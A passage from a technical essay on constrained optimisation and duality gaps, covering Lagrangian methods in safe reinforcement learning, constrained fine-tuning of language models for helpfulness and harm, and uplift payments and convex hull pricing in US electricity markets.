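To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues removed the planned path to the limit and the automatic choice of gain one at a time. On Racecar Goal with PPO, the full method broke the limit in 33% of episodes. The rate rose to 54% without one component and 65% without the other, although two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which component. Both versions still broke the limit less often than PID, which did so in 79% of episodes.

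Some of the improvement may come from extra caution. On a Hopper speed task, the new controller with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm closely related to PPO, reduced the share of violating episodes from 39% to 1%. But the average cost was only 12, less than half the limit, and the reward was 25% lower than with PID. A PID controller with a lower limit might have produced similar results. Caution can't explain all of the improvement, however, because on a Swimmer task the new controller earned more reward than PID with the same learning algorithm and violated the limit less often.

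Staying within the limit during training also doesn't guarantee the best final policy. In a comparison of seven methods on HalfCheetah, with three seeds each, an older Lagrangian method called PDO broke the limit most often during training, in 32% of episodes, but its final policies had the highest reward, 2,469, and the lowest constraint cost, 5.8. A version of the new controller that never broke the limit in training ended with a reward of 1,642 and a cost of 10.2. PDO is the better choice for a simulated robot, because crashes in training do no damage and only the final policy matters, but the new controller might well be better for a robot that learns in a real warehouse.

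### What an average hides

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, looked at the spread of costs between episodes. They used a version of Safety Gym in which an unsafe area lies near the goal and the robot pays for every step it spends inside. Since the robot starts at a random place, some episodes offer an easy safe route and others don't. The results for the Car robot, taken from training data, are:

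| Method | Average cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Average task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73.00 | 2.91 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 | 2.91 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83.00 | 2.91 |
| Limit on the worst 1% | 1.02 | 0 | 39.00 | 2.72 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.81 |

Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, which they state as 20 for the Point robot. The plain Lagrangian method's average cost was below this limit, at 16.65, but at least one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, and the 99% quantile was over three times the limit. The PID controller had a lower average but an even higher 99% quantile. Both methods aim only to control the average, so these results don't mean that either failed. An agent can offset high costs in hard episodes with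 low costs in easy ones.

The test was also easy, because an agent with no constraint already averaged about 20, so the correct price was close to zero. The constraint was more demanding in Reacher, a robot-arm task with a limit of 10, where the unconstrained average was 18.15. The plain Lagrangian method averaged 6.44, well within the limit, but its 90% quantile was 12.44. Sootla and colleagues caution that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task.

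Their alternative, Sauté (from "safety augmented"), gives the agent a budget d for each episode and shows it how much is left. If z is the remaining budget and l the cost of the current step, then, ignoring discounting,

new z = old z − l, starting from z = d.

Costs are never negative, so a spent budget can't recover, and staying within the limit for the whole episode means keeping z at or above zero at every step. The agent observes z as part of its state. Once z is negative, a fixed penalty n replaces the usual reward at every step. If n is infinite, any policy whose expected penalty is finite obeys the limit with probability one. In practice n is finite, so the guarantee is approximate.

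A Sauté agent has to meet the limit in each episode, whereas the agent of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, which observes its multipliers, meets its limits only as a long-run average. The stricter requirement usually lowers reward. On Car Goal, Sauté earned 2.81, about 3% less than the plain Lagrangian method, and with the Point robot it earned about 6% less. In most Point episodes it earned as much as the Lagrangian method, but in a few it gave up reward to stay safe. Both losses are small compared with the variation between episodes.

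The penalty seems easier to choose than a price. On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, Sootla and colleagues tried penalties n from 0 to 100,000, and the average cost stayed between 37.6 and 38.4. Even n = 0 worked, presumably because an agent that exceeds the budget earns no further reward. They saw more outliers at the two highest values, which they attribute to numerical problems. When they hid the remaining budget from the agent, it became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and performed worse at its task.

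Showing the agent its budget also makes it possible to change the limit after training. Agents trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 produced fewer outliers at 40 and 80 than training only at 60.

Sauté didn't eliminate violations. On Car Goal, the 99% quantile of episode cost was zero but the average was 0.22, so the 1% or fewer of episodes with any cost must have averaged at least 22, slightly more than the unconstrained agent's average. Sootla and colleagues say that their method does not address violations during training, because the agent still has to learn which actions use up its budget.

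## Experiments with neural classifiers and language models

The limits placed on classifiers and language models have the same form as those on the simulated robots. A developer may cap the size of a network, set a minimum for how often it assigns a label, or limit how harmful its responses are on average. Most experiments with these models test whether the trained model meets the limit, and few examine violations during training.

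### Searching for the right penalty

Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most half of its weights active. They penalised each active weight by a fixed coefficient and used bisection to find the right one. They started with one value that was too low and one that was too high, then set the coefficient for each new run to the geometric mean of the two closest values on either side of the target.

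| Run | Penalty coefficient | Share of weights active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower starting value | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Upper starting value | 1 | 25.3% |
| 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues count the fifth run as a success, although it misses the limit by half a percentage point. The seven runs take 57 minutes in total, about 8 minutes each. They say that a constrained method needs only one run, but they cite earlier work from 2022 to support this. They report how long their own constrained run took, but not how many weights it left active.

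They also say that pruning more than necessary hurts performance. Their figures don't show this, because every network in the table had a training accuracy between 99.96% and 100%, including the one with a quarter of its weights active. Performance might drop on a harder task or on new data.

Another of their experiments compares fixed and learned prices more directly. Half of the examples belong to class 0, but a linear classifier has to assign at least 70% of all examples to that class. It must therefore mislabel at least a fifth of the examples, which limits its accuracy to 80%. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 19 values, from 0.0001 to 100, first as penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for a learned price.

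Every coefficient up to 1 left the share of class 0 near 50%, and every coefficient from 4.6 upwards pushed it to nearly 100%. Only 2.15 gave something in between, a share of 76% with an accuracy of 74%. With a learned price, 15 of the 19 step sizes gave an accuracy of about 80% and a share of either 70% or 69.75%. (The shares move in steps of 0.25 points, which implies 400 examples rather than the 200 that the paper describes, so 69.75% is one example short.)

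The four smallest step sizes failed because training was too short. The violation starts at about 0.2, so in 10,000 iterations a step size of 0.0001 can raise the price by at most 0.2. The fixed penalties had little effect until they reached somewhere between 1 and 2.15. A step size of 0.001 can raise the price to at most 2, and that run ended at 60%.

The fixed penalty might have done better on a finer grid, since neighbouring coefficients differed by a factor of more than two, but someone would still have to know which range to search. The learned price was also based on better information. Gradient descent can't directly optimize a count of labels, so both methods trained the classifier on a smooth estimate of the share, but the learned price was adjusted using the actual count.

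Updating a Lagrange multiplier added 5.2% to the training time of the linear classifier and 1.6% to that of the digit network. Both increases are about the size of the ordinary variation between runs. One extra run to tune a penalty takes far more time.

### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues use these experiments to support their case against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They note that no coefficient works for some problems, such as the cosine example. They also point out that a penalty coefficient differs from an ordinary training setting such as the learning rate, because a bad choice may produce a good solution to a different problem rather than a poor solution to the intended one.

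They also argue that a penalty weakens the requirement itself, because training can trade some compliance for performance. Somebody then has to check compliance afterwards, and may be tempted to relax the requirement for a modest gain in accuracy. This argument is less decisive for neural networks, because a learned multiplier doesn't guarantee compliance either, and the final model needs the same check. The advantage of the constrained version is that it specifies the required level of compliance in advance.

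Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty gives developers a single loss that works with standard software, and that moderate tuning often produces an acceptable model. They agree that penalties also suit quantities with no clear threshold, such as the size of the weights, where a strict limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. They also acknowledge that constrained training can be unstable and adds settings of its own, but argue that these difficulties call for better methods for constrained training and don't justify solving an easier problem instead.

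Finally, they concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, and reply that penalties don't generalise any better. That is true statistically, but a learned price also leaves no margin, because it stops rising as soon as the training data meet the limit. If a model's true error rate is exactly at the limit, a fresh sample will show a violation about half the time, and overfitting makes violations more likely. A developer can compensate by training with a stricter limit or by measuring the violation on separate data.

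Ramirez and colleagues prefer other methods to multipliers when a designer can build the constraint into the network's architecture, or can move each update back to the nearest feasible point with little computation. For large networks whose constraints have no such structure, which is the usual situation with language models, they suggest trying primal-dual methods first.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

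A language model is a policy too, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. Developers often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. A single reward hides conflicts between safety and helpfulness, such as when refusing a dangerous request is safe but unhelpful.

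In 2023, Dai and colleagues proposed a method called Safe RLHF that keeps the two apart. As Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, describe it, annotators judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The first set of judgements trains a reward model r, and the second trains a cost model c. Fine-tuning then aims to

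maximise E[r] − β × KL subject to E[c] ≤ τ.

E[r] and E[c] are averages over prompts and responses, and τ is the limit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. At each price λ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises r − λc minus the KL penalty, and the subgradient rule updates λ.

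Limiting the cost of every response would come closer to what people want from a safe model. Du and colleagues explain that most methods limit the average cost instead, because the stricter problem is hard to solve with a neural network.

The developers of Safe RLHF trained their publicly released model, Beaver-v3, with a cost limit of −3, a starting price of 1 and a learning rate of 0.04 for the price. The other fine-tuning experiments described below also used research models, with at most 7 billion parameters.

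### A search over one price

Training a network's weights is a nonconvex problem, but the Safe RLHF problem is convex if the policy can be any probability distribution over complete responses. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities, and the KL divergence is convex in them. The duality gap is therefore zero if some policy has an expected cost strictly below τ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) base their LARA method on this convexity in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

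The best policy at a given price also has an explicit formula. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by

exp((r − λc)/β)

and rescales the results for each prompt so that they add up to one. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

D(λ) = β × E[log E_ref(exp((r − λc)/β))] + λτ,

where E_ref averages over the reference model's responses to a prompt and the outer E averages over prompts. Since the original problem is a maximisation, the best price now minimises D(λ). The slope of D(λ) is τ minus the expected cost of the best policy at that price. Its curvature is the average variance of the cost among that policy's responses to the same prompt, divided by β, which can't be negative. Expected cost therefore never rises with the price, and a binary search finds the price at which it equals τ. A problem with an astronomical number of probabilities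 becomes a search over one number.

The KL penalty also solves the problem of primal recovery. Like the entropy bonus in the monitoring problem, it makes the best policy at each price unique, so the policy at the optimal price stays within the limit. How precise the price must be depends on β. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model: a harmful answer with a reward and cost of 1, and a refusal with a reward and cost of 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.1, so the model may give the harmful answer at most 10% of the time.

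| Price λ | Harmful answers, β = 1 | Harmful answers, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.22 | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 3.2 | 10% | practically none |

Setting the price 0.1 too low raises the share of harmful answers from 10% to about 11% when β = 1 and to 23% when β = 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the two responses tie at a price of 1, so the price doesn't determine how often the model should give each.

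LARA leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It estimates the price λ from sample responses to a small set of calibration prompts, then scores new responses by r − λc. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the model generates N responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. Chittepu and colleagues report that LARA worked best among the methods that don't retrain the model and came close to fine-tuning.

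Chittepu and colleagues say that the price keeps its exact meaning for methods that score whole responses, such as best-of-N. They call it a heuristic for methods that steer each token (a word or part of a word), because the exact probabilities would require a sum over every possible continuation. But best-of-N isn't exact either. In the example with β = 1 and a price of 3.2, the refusal always scores higher, so the user receives the harmful answer only if all N samples are harmful. That happens 25% of the time with two samples and 6% with four, while the limit is 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also acknowledge that the price may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those the model receives in use.

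### The gap in a finite network

Fine-tuning restricts the policy to what one network can represent, and the problem is nonconvex in the network's weights. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, prove that the duality gap is then at most

(β + B + BΛ) × ν.

B is a bound on the sizes of the reward and constraint functions, and Λ is the sum of the optimal prices for a slightly tightened version of the convex problem. The approximation error ν must be large enough that, for every policy and prompt, some setting of the weights comes within ν of the policy in both response probabilities and KL divergence. The theorem also assumes that the network can satisfy the constraints with some margin. With β = 0.1, B = 1 and Λ = 2, an error of ν = 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.031.

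An error of 0.01 is hard to achieve because of the KL condition. A long response can easily have a reference probability of e^(−500), and a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 500. A network that gives it 99.9% of the time has almost the same response probabilities, but its KL divergence is lower by about 0.5. If the network can't get any closer, ν is at least 0.5 and the bound exceeds 1.5, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. As with the earlier bounds for networks, approximating the solution to a slightly tightened problem would be enough, but nobody knows how well a language model can do this.

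*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a language model forget part of its training data while limiting the increase in its loss on the rest. Entesari and colleagues concede that strong duality may fail for a finite network, but they assume that modern models are expressive enough for the approximation to be close. If the limit allows the loss on the retained data to rise by, say, 5%, the original model is strictly within it, so Slater's condition holds. Starting within the limit doesn't keep the model there during training, however, because the algorithm trains at a fixed price for a while before it begins to update the price.

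Chen and colleagues tested their method on models that turn questions into database queries. The reward was 1 for a query that returned the right result and 0 otherwise. Five constraints each required a property, such as the correct format, an executable query or a sufficiently long response, in at least 95% of cases. They compared the method with SQL-R1, whose developers had combined several rewards by hand. With 3 billion parameters, the constrained model answered 82.0% of questions correctly on one standard test set, compared with 79.3% for a version of SQL-R1 that they retrained. On a harder set called BIRD, the figures were 55.0% and 51.3%. With 7 billion parameters, the constrained model reached 61.9% on BIRD, ahead of the retrained SQL-R1 at 60.9% but behind the 63.1% that SQL-R1's developers had reported.

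These are good results for a method that needs no hand-chosen weights, but the two methods also use different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the prices. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model met the 95% limits, and Chen and colleagues show the constraint levels only as curves during training.

### Learning from comparisons at a price

Safe RLHF requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues train only two models by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

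Their derivation uses the formula for the best policy twice. Let π_r be the best policy for the reward alone, and π_λ the best policy for r − λc. Dividing one formula by the other gives

λc = β × log(π_r/π_λ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. So Du and colleagues first train π_r on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. They then train π_λ so that the logarithm of π_r/π_λ predicts which response annotators judged more harmful. This lowers the probability of harmful responses relative to π_r, and the price controls by how much. With a fixed price, training needs one 96-gigabyte processor, whereas Beaver-v3 needed eight 80-gigabyte ones.

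In the full algorithm, people then label a sample of the new model's responses as safe or unsafe, the algorithm uses these labels to estimate the cost and update the price, and the cycle repeats K times. The theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation by a term that shrinks like 1/√K, plus errors from limited data. It applies to a model drawn at random from the K saved ones so, as with any mixture policy, it doesn't show that any single saved model is feasible. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompt–response pairs, so it is far too large to be useful for long responses.

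The experiments differ from this algorithm. One version fixes the price at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained at a price of 2 and learns the price for only 20 steps, using an existing cost model instead of human labels. In this second version, the price rose while the estimated cost was over the limit and fell afterwards.

Du and colleagues trained the learned version with four different limits and scored the results with a second cost model:

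| Cost limit in training | Average cost in the test | Average helpfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | −2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | 3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and more harmful, as expected. Three of the four test costs are far above the training limits, but the trained models may still have met their limits, because the two cost models may use different scales. A limit stated in one cost model's units may therefore mean little in another's. Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 improved helpfulness by 5.7 points, so the result either is extremely sensitive to the limit or varies a lot between runs.

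The table is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Du and colleagues say learning the price with a limit of 1.495 clearly improved on their fixed-price models. But they also report that a model with the price fixed at 3 had an average cost of −10.6 and a helpfulness score of 0.14 on the same test, which is better on both measures than the learned-price model in the table.

A fixed price doesn't hold cost at a fixed level. When Du and colleagues trained π_r on only 1% of the helpfulness comparisons and kept the price at 3, the final model's average cost fell from −10.6 to −12.1, and its helpfulness fell too. Beaver-v3 did better than all the DPO-based models on the main safety test, but Du and colleagues' models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

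### A limit for every training example

Hounie and colleagues tested whether giving every training example its own limit and price reduces the largest violations. In their safety experiment, the model has to refuse each harmful prompt with at least a certain probability and each harmless prompt with at most a certain probability. The objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model.

The same approach was applied to two other tasks: choosing whether to call a software tool, ask a follow-up question or decline, and ranking search results so that relevant passages come first but short ones get preference. The table gives the average violation over the worst 5% of test examples and the average objective over all test examples. Lower is better for both.

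| Task and measure | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit on every example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, violation | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Refusals, objective | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Tool choice, violation | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Tool choice, objective | 8.2 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Ranking, violation | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Ranking, objective | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |

Individual limits reduced the worst violations on all three tasks but didn't remove them. In the ranking task, a tighter average limit and a larger fixed penalty each lowered the average violation but left the largest violations almost unchanged.

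Hounie and colleagues say that individual limits also gave a better objective than average limits on every task, but on tool choice the average limit did slightly better. On the other two tasks, the results can't reflect the true optima if the limits are equal. A model that meets the limit on every example also meets it on average, so the best model under the average limit must be at least as good. The average-limit runs probably stopped well short of their optimum or generalised worse. Either would be a practical reason to use individual limits, but not evidence about the duality gap.

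On held-out harmful prompts, the model with individual limits refused every time, and its success rate in a standard test of helpfulness fell by 5%. Models with average limits reached the same refusal rate, but their success rate fell by 9%. On a different set of safety prompts, a cost model classified 4% of responses from the model with individual limits as harmful, compared with 29% with a fixed penalty, and 22% and 47% with two settings of the average limit. The 22% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 30 points.

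Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because of a mislabelled example. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training loosen individual limits, with a penalty on the square of the loosening. In their safety test, loosening the limits kept the model closer to the helpful reference but raised the share of harmful responses from 4% to 23% or 40%, depending on the penalty. They leave open the theoretical question of how well limits on training examples carry over to new examples, although the reduction in large violations did carry over in these tests.

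### The cost model's errors

In Safe RLHF and similar methods, the cost is the output of a trained model, so a language model can meet the limit and still be unsafe. Comparisons between responses determine only differences in cost, so adding 10 to every cost would fit them equally well. Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" set the zero point. In the model that Du and colleagues use, a response with a cost of zero is equally likely to be labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

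Optimisation makes errors in the cost model worse. For example, two equally helpful responses to the same prompt might both have a true cost of 1 and be equally likely under the reference model. Suppose the cost model scores the first correctly but mistakenly gives the second −1. With β = 1 and a price of 2, the best policy gives the second response about 55 times as often as the first. Its average score is −0.96, which is within a limit of zero, but its average true cost is still 1. A higher price would make the policy give the wrongly scored response even more often.

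Testing with a different scorer helps only if the two scorers make different mistakes. Du and colleagues tested with a cost model from the same project as the one that updated their price, so the two may share errors. They also used GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, to judge the responses, but it tended to rate safer models as more helpful too, perhaps because the test consisted of safety-sensitive questions. Human labels would avoid both problems. The algorithm in their theorem uses human labels to update the price, but in the experiments they used a cost model instead because collecting human feedback during training is expensive.

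## Electricity markets: a duality gap paid as money

A duality gap is easier to see in a wholesale electricity market than in a neural network. Every day, grid operators in the United States find a near-optimal solution to a large constrained problem and set prices. If a power company would lose money at those prices by following the solution, the operator usually pays it extra.

### Choosing which plants to run

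Electricity is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand at almost every moment. In much of the United States, an independent system operator collects offers from power companies and decides which plants run. *An Application of Lagrangian Relaxation to Scheduling in Power-Generation Systems* splits this task into two decisions. Unit commitment decides which generating units are in use at each time, and economic dispatch divides the demand among them.

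Hogan (2021) sets out a standard version of the problem in *Electricity Market Design*. Each unit has a start-up cost, a "no-load" cost for every period it stays on, and a fuel cost that depends on its output. A unit is either off or running between a minimum and a maximum output, and there is a limit on how fast its output can change. The operator minimises the total cost of meeting demand without overloading any transmission line.

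The on-off decisions make the problem nonconvex. If a unit can produce either nothing or anything from 50 to 100 MWh (megawatt-hours) in an hour, then 25 MWh lies between two allowed outputs but is not allowed itself. Start-up and no-load costs have a similar effect, because halving a unit's output does not reduce them.

Suppose a price λ per MWh replaces the requirement to meet demand. The Lagrangian is

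total cost + λ × (demand − total output).

Apart from λ × demand, this is a sum of one term per plant, its cost minus λ times its output. That is the plant's profit with the sign reversed, so minimising the Lagrangian means letting every owner choose the most profitable output at the price λ. The dual function is therefore

D(λ) = λ × demand − the sum of the highest profits.

### One plant and a gap of $100

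For example, suppose a single plant with a capacity of 100 MWh costs $1,000 to switch on and $40 per MWh to run. Demand is 90 MWh. The only feasible schedule produces exactly 90 MWh, so P* = 1,000 + 90 × 40 = $4,600.

| Price per MWh | Output the owner would choose | Highest possible profit | Profit from producing 90 | D(λ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | 0 | $0 | −$1,000 | $3,600 |
| $50 | 0 or 100 | $0 | −$100 | $4,500 |
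| $51.11 | 100 | $111 | $0 | $4,489 |
| $60 | 100 | $1,000 | $800 | $4,400 |

The best dual value is $4,500, at a price of $50, so the duality gap is $100. No price leads the owner to choose 90 MWh. Once the plant is on, every extra MWh either adds to profit or reduces it, so the best output is always 0 or 100 MWh. At $50, producing 90 MWh brings in $4,500 and costs $4,600, so the owner loses $100, which equals the gap.

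Real plants can't be nine-tenths on, but if this one could, it would pay $900 of its fixed cost, and producing 90 MWh would cost $4,500 in total, which is the dual value.

### The price that minimises uplift

To keep the plant on schedule, the operator can add a side payment, called uplift, to the market price. Define it as the highest profit the owner could earn at the market price minus the profit from following the schedule. In the example,

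uplift = highest profit − (90λ − 4,600) = 4,600 − D(λ).

Uplift at any price is therefore P* − D(λ). It is $1,000 at a price of $40, $200 at $60, and lowest at $50, where it equals the duality gap of $100. With many plants, the same algebra applies to the sum of their uplifts.

Gribik, Hogan and Pope (2007), in *Market-Clearing Electricity Prices and Energy Uplift*, established this link between the gap and the smallest possible uplift. The prices that minimize uplift are called convex hull prices because each is a slope of the convex envelope of the cost curve. *Convex Hull, IP and European Electricity Pricing in a European Power Exchanges* (2018) derives the same identity for markets where buyers also submit bids. If the gap is zero, the market price alone is enough to keep everyone on schedule, and *Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) notes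 that such prices exist only in that case.

Prices that minimize uplift don't necessarily minimize the bill. *On the Formulation Dependence of Convex Hull Pricing* (Zhao, Schiro and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a demand of 210 MWh. One plant can produce up to 200 MWh at $10/MWh, and the other produces either 50 MWh at $20/MWh or nothing. The cheapest schedule takes 160 MWh from the first and 50 MWh from the second, and costs $2,600.

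| | Price of $10 | Price of $20 (convex hull price) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of the expensive plant | $500 | $0 |
| Profit the cheap plant misses by producing 160 instead of 200 | $0 | $400 |
| Total uplift | $500 | $400 |
| Customers pay, including uplift | $2,600 | $4,600 |

The higher price saves $100 of uplift but adds $2,100 to what customers pay for energy, because they pay the same price for every MWh. The extra money goes to the cheap plant. We can't tell from the duality gap whether that is a waste or a useful reward for building cheap plants.

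### What operators actually pay

The theorem covers any profit that an owner misses by following the schedule, but operators usually pay for less. *Convex Hull Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Schiro, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes make-whole payments, which cover a plant's losses, from lost-opportunity payments, which raise its profit to the highest possible. At $51.11 in the one-plant example, the owner breaks even and needs no make-whole payment, but misses a profit of $111 by not running at full capacity.

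ISO New England operates the grid in six north-eastern states. Schiro and colleagues, who worked there, report that it gave plants make-whole payments, paid for lost opportunities only in special situations, and otherwise relied on penalties for plants that departed from their schedules. Electricity buyers as a group generally pay for uplift, and there is no clear rule for who should pay, according to slides by Hytowitz (2020).

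A convex hull price can increase make-whole payments. In an example by Schiro and colleagues, demand is 35 MWh. A flexible plant that must stay on meets it at $50 per MWh, while a cheaper plant stays off because it can only produce exactly 50 MWh, for $500. At a price of $50 per MWh, neither plant loses money, although the cheaper one forgoes a profit of $2,000. The convex hull price is $10 per MWh, the average cost of the plant that is off. This price lowers total uplift as the theorem defines it, but the running plant loses $40 on each MWh and needs a make-whole payment of $1,400.

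The gap also depends on how the operator formulates the problem. In the 210 MWh example, the expensive plant has to run, so the operator might add a constraint requiring this to help the software find the schedule faster. The schedule stays the same, but Zhao and colleagues show that the convex hull price falls from $20 to $10. The dual value rises to $2,600, which closes the gap, because under the theorem switching the plant off no longer counts as an option its owner gives up. The plant still loses $500, which the operator still has to pay.

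In another example from Zhao and colleagues, which includes a transmission line, the gap is $300 but no plant needs any uplift. The $300 is the profit that a company renting out the line would miss, because the schedule leaves 30 MWh of the line's capacity unused while prices at its two ends differ by $10 per MWh. No such company exists in these markets, so Zhao and colleagues warn that the actual uplift may differ from the gap. Some of the $300 can still become a real cost, because operators sell financial contracts that pay out according to price differences between places.

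Prices from a problem with a duality gap can also violate complementary slackness, the rule that a constraint with slack has a price of zero. Schiro and colleagues describe a system that needs 20 MW of spare capacity and has 25 MW, yet the convex hull price of spare capacity is $70 per MWh. An operator would have trouble explaining to customers why they should pay for spare capacity when the system already has more than it needs.

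For reasons like these, ISO New England opposed adopting convex hull pricing in 2015. MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, was more favourable and developed a modified version. Schiro and colleagues object that any modification loses the guarantee of minimum uplift. Even the unmodified method guarantees minimum uplift only over the operator's whole planning period, during which real-time forecasts keep changing.

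Computing the prices is difficult too. Hogan says that solving the dual problem works in theory but converges slowly. In ISO New England's experiments, the dual value barely changed near its peak, so a wide range of prices passed the test for being optimal, and the operator would have had to choose among them. An easier approach is to let the on-off variables take fractional values, such as nine-tenths of a plant. Hogan notes that this gives the exact convex hull prices when nothing links one period to the next, and may give good approximations otherwise.

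### From Lagrangian relaxation to mixed-integer programming

Operators once used Lagrangian relaxation to find the schedule itself. A program sets a price for each hour, schedules each generating unit separately at those prices, and then updates the prices. *Optimal Short-Term Scheduling of Large-Scale Power Systems* (1983) describes such a method, whose computing time typically grew only in proportion to the number of units. With more units, the duality gap also shrank relative to total cost, as the Shapley–Folkman theorem suggests it would.

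Even when the duality gap is small, the program has to repair the priced schedule to meet demand, a step called primal recovery. With hundreds of plants, many repairs may cost almost the same in total but switch on different plants. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren cite earlier work showing that such schedules can give individual plants very different profits. The owner of a plant that runs in only one of two schedules would therefore care which is chosen, even if their total costs are within 0.1% of each other.

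Sioshansi and colleagues say that most operators used Lagrangian relaxation because it was the only practical method for systems of their size. Faster computers and better algorithms then made mixed-integer programming practical. This method keeps the on-off variables as whole numbers and searches for a feasible schedule by branch and bound. US operators, including PJM in the East, switched to it. They no longer had to build a schedule from prices, but the dispute over near-ties remained, because a solver that stops slightly short of the optimum still returns one of many schedules that are nearly equal in cost.

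Sun's *A Novel Decomposition and Coordination Approach for Large Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* uses a form of augmented Lagrangian for the shared constraints and mixed-integer programming for each plant's own schedule. On test cases from MISO, the method found near-optimal schedules within the time limit and clearly outperformed a standard mixed-integer solver.

### Uplift in PJM's accounts

Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, reports PJM's uplift payments. The 2023 figures below come from its *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025), and the others from its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

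| Year | Uplift | Total billing | Uplift as a share of billing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $156.9 million | $48.50 billion | 0.3% |
| 2024 | $269.8 million | $51.71 billion | 0.5% |
| 2025 | $764.8 million | $80.49 billion | 1.0% |

Uplift nearly tripled in 2025, while the average real-time energy price rose by 50%. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitoring Report* (2026) puts uplift that year at $0.94 per MWh, or 1.1% of the total cost of wholesale power.

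These figures don't measure PJM's duality gap, because they leave out most of the profits that plants miss without being compensated and include payments that have little to do with nonconvexity. PJM says that its day-ahead market doesn't always secure enough reserves, so it has committed plants outside the market to cover the risk of a shortage. PJM (2025) also named hot weather and high demand as contributing factors in July 2025, when uplift exceeded $800,000 on 26 days. The figures do show that prices alone don't cover the cost of the schedule PJM wants, and that the shortfall is small compared with the whole market.

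### The operator still imposes the schedule

No US operator relies on prices alone to balance supply and demand. As Schiro and colleagues describe it, the operator first commits the plants, then sets their outputs, and then calculates the prices. The schedule meets the forecast demand whatever the prices turn out to be, so satisfying the constraint doesn't depend on finding the right price first. If the operator in the one-plant example only announced a price of $50 and let the owner choose the output, supply would be either 90 MWh short or 10 MWh over.

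Even with uplift, the price can't fully replace the schedule, because the payment has to depend on following the schedule. Suppose the operator paid the owner $100 regardless of output. At a price of $50, the owner would then make $100 by producing 0 or 100 MWh and nothing by producing 90. The payment makes 90 MWh as profitable as 0 or 100 only if the owner loses it by producing any other amount. Schiro and colleagues therefore suggest withholding uplift from plants that deviate too far from their assigned output.
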